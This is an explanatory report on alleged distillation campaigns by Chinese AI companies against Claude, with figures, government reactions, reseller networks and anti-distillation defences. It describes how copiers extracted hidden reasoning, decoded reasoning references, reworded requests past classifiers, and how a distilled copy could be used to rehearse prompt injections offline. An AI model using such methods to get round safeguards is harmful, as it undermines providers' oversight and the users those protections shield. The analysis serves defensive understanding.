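In a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed. The same month, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic, which has published the most detail, accused three Chinese companies in its February report of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and its September report named seven.

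| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
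| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

In a 10 June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic had already attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba for the period from 22 April to 5 June. The September count covers some of the same dates, so the two figures can't be added together.

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

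Anthropic says some of the companies also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days, showed its users Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of programming tools. The relayed text included passwords, company documents and surveillance data, and users didn't know it was being sent to another provider.

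DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately reply to questions in February, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Alibaba did not immediately reply in June either. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a technique the whole industry uses.

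The American government addressed the issue in Kratsios's April memo. According to ASIS International, the White House planned to share information about foreign campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Existing export controls are little help because they cover chips and software transfers. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Fortune (2026).

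*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to build Kimi K3. After US officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and applied a double standard because, it said, many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry did not name any of these companies in its statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

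In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusations formal in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese AI companies.

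### How much of the rivals' progress came from copying

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student model learned.

Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software, so many of the exchanges were not training examples. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report come to 150 million tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 151 billion. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens in their initial training, so Claude's answers can't have replaced that stage. They could still have mattered a great deal later, because companies teach reasoning and tool use with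 far less data. Measuring the effect on Qwen would require training it again without Claude's answers, which only Alibaba could do.

It is especially unclear how much Kimi K3 owes to Fable 5. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's September report gives little support for this, since its account of Moonshot is mostly about the older Opus models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some praised the model's technical innovations. The Ministry of Commerce argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on them. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, only weeks after Fable 5, which is too short a time to build a model from scratch on Fable's answers. But MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a company can start using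 a new model's answers late in training.

The agencies' advisory also contains at least one claim that can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These mistakes are a reason to treat the advisory's list of teacher and student models with caution, but they don't undermine Anthropic's records of its own traffic.

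Anthropic has interests here too. It competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. It has not published the logs outsiders would need to check its attributions. But three American companies have reported such campaigns, and Anthropic's descriptions are detailed enough that large-scale copying very probably took place. Tian is also right that distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the stolen payment cards and the lack of permission, and a company can be guilty of these whether or not its model benefited much.

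### Why resellers make the queries hard to link

In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive from hundreds of accounts. The provider therefore has to link requests that the copier has spread across accounts.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers, often called "transfer stations". The resellers create accounts with false identities or use stolen credentials, and spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms that offer Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, the traffic moved to the other, which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

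Spreading requests across many accounts can hide a campaign. At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit on daily use might catch that, although a busy programming agent can also make hundreds of requests. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests went through 5,380 accounts over ten days. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, and a limit that low would shut out most paying customers.

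Resale makes detection harder in another way, because a copier can buy answers that somebody else requested. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to run a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges. In these cases the requests come from people using the models for real work, so a provider may find nothing unusual.

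Each company also sees only its own share of the traffic. A cloud platform may know who pays the bill, while the provider sees the wording of the requests. A service that routes requests to many models may remove the customer's details before passing them on. The three agencies recommend that providers, cloud platforms and routing services compare what they see, and Anthropic already shares technical signs of these campaigns with other companies. A thorough comparison would require pooling records of what ordinary people ask, which would reduce their privacy.

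### What the defences cost honest users

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training a copy, and Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Copiers have kept finding ways around this. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Claude also returns a coded reference that lets a later request continue from the same reasoning, and Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn this reference back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in such attacks. These measures also hinder people who want to find the faulty step in Claude's reasoning and developers who edit old messages to keep a conversation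 short.

A provider can instead leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training a copy. An early method, Antidistillation Sampling, changes how the teacher model picks its tokens. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method could make a model switch languages in the middle of an English problem or fill its reasoning with meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was correct. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that existing methods either leave signs that a copier can detect or make the reasoning too obscure to help a user.

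Newer methods rewrite the teacher's reasoning after it has been produced. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger losses for stronger students, perhaps because they learned the corrupted patterns better. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also keeps the teacher's answer and changes only the reasoning, since earlier attempts to protect the reasoning often made it read less naturally. A determined copier might reverse some of the effect by having another model tidy the text, as Zhipu did with Claude.

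The three security agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. Some suspects will be innocent, and they won't know that their answers are worse. People reacted angrily when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with developing frontier models. Anthropic had expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that hidden limits do far more harm than one would expect from such a small share of traffic, because anyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning will wonder whether it was sabotage.

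Fable 5's safeguards against distillation were visible from the start. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers for detecting copying at launch, and users can see that something has happened when a request is flagged. Anthropic has given no false-alarm rate for these classifiers. The 0.03% figure applied only to the hidden limits, and thezvi's rough estimate that Fable's safeguards interrupt 5% of ordinary requests covers biology, hacking and frontier-model work. Some researchers who study how models work joked, or perhaps complained, that they now avoid words such as "improve" to get past the filters.

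Making limits visible also helps copiers, who can see which requests trigger a classifier and reword them until they pass. For this reason, Anthropic said that making its hidden limits visible would mean more false alarms while it improved them. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills, which is some evidence that Fable's safeguards deter copiers. However, the safeguards that stopped Zhipu were the ones against hacking, and its staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged easier.

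Checking accounts affects fewer honest people, but they still outnumber copiers so heavily that even a good detector will wrongly flag many of them. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones. Banning them all would seriously harm the provider's honest customers. Anthropic instead asks some suspicious users to prove their identity and bans those who don't. This is more reasonable, though some honest people will be unable or unwilling to comply. Fable 5 users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

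A provider can watermark its model's answers without interrupting anyone, by giving the word choices a faint statistical pattern. A student model trained on enough of those answers may pick up the pattern, which would be evidence of copying. *Answer-then-Edit* points out that this check comes too late to prevent the copying. It could still help settle disputes like the one over Kimi K3, if the pattern survives cleaning and people other than the accuser can test for it.

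### Using a copy to prepare other attacks

An attacker with a copy of the model can practise prompt injections on their own machine without the provider noticing. They can make unlimited attempts and, because they have the copy's weights, calculate how each change to a hostile text affects the output. Attacks often work on more than one model, so a text that works on the copy might also work on the original.

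However, a distilled copy is probably a poor substitute for a well-defended model for testing attacks. The campaigns collected Claude's reasoning, code and tool use, but not its reactions to hostile emails, so the copy may lack the resistance that Anthropic trained into Claude. In Gray Swan's public competition, attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker would usually learn more from an ordinary account on the real product, at some risk of detection.

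A recovered last layer is exact but reveals little about how the model responds to hostile text. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in knowing the layer itself. They thought it might improve other attacks but did not test this. A distilled copy without safeguards needs no further attack to be useful to someone who wants help that the original model refuses to give.
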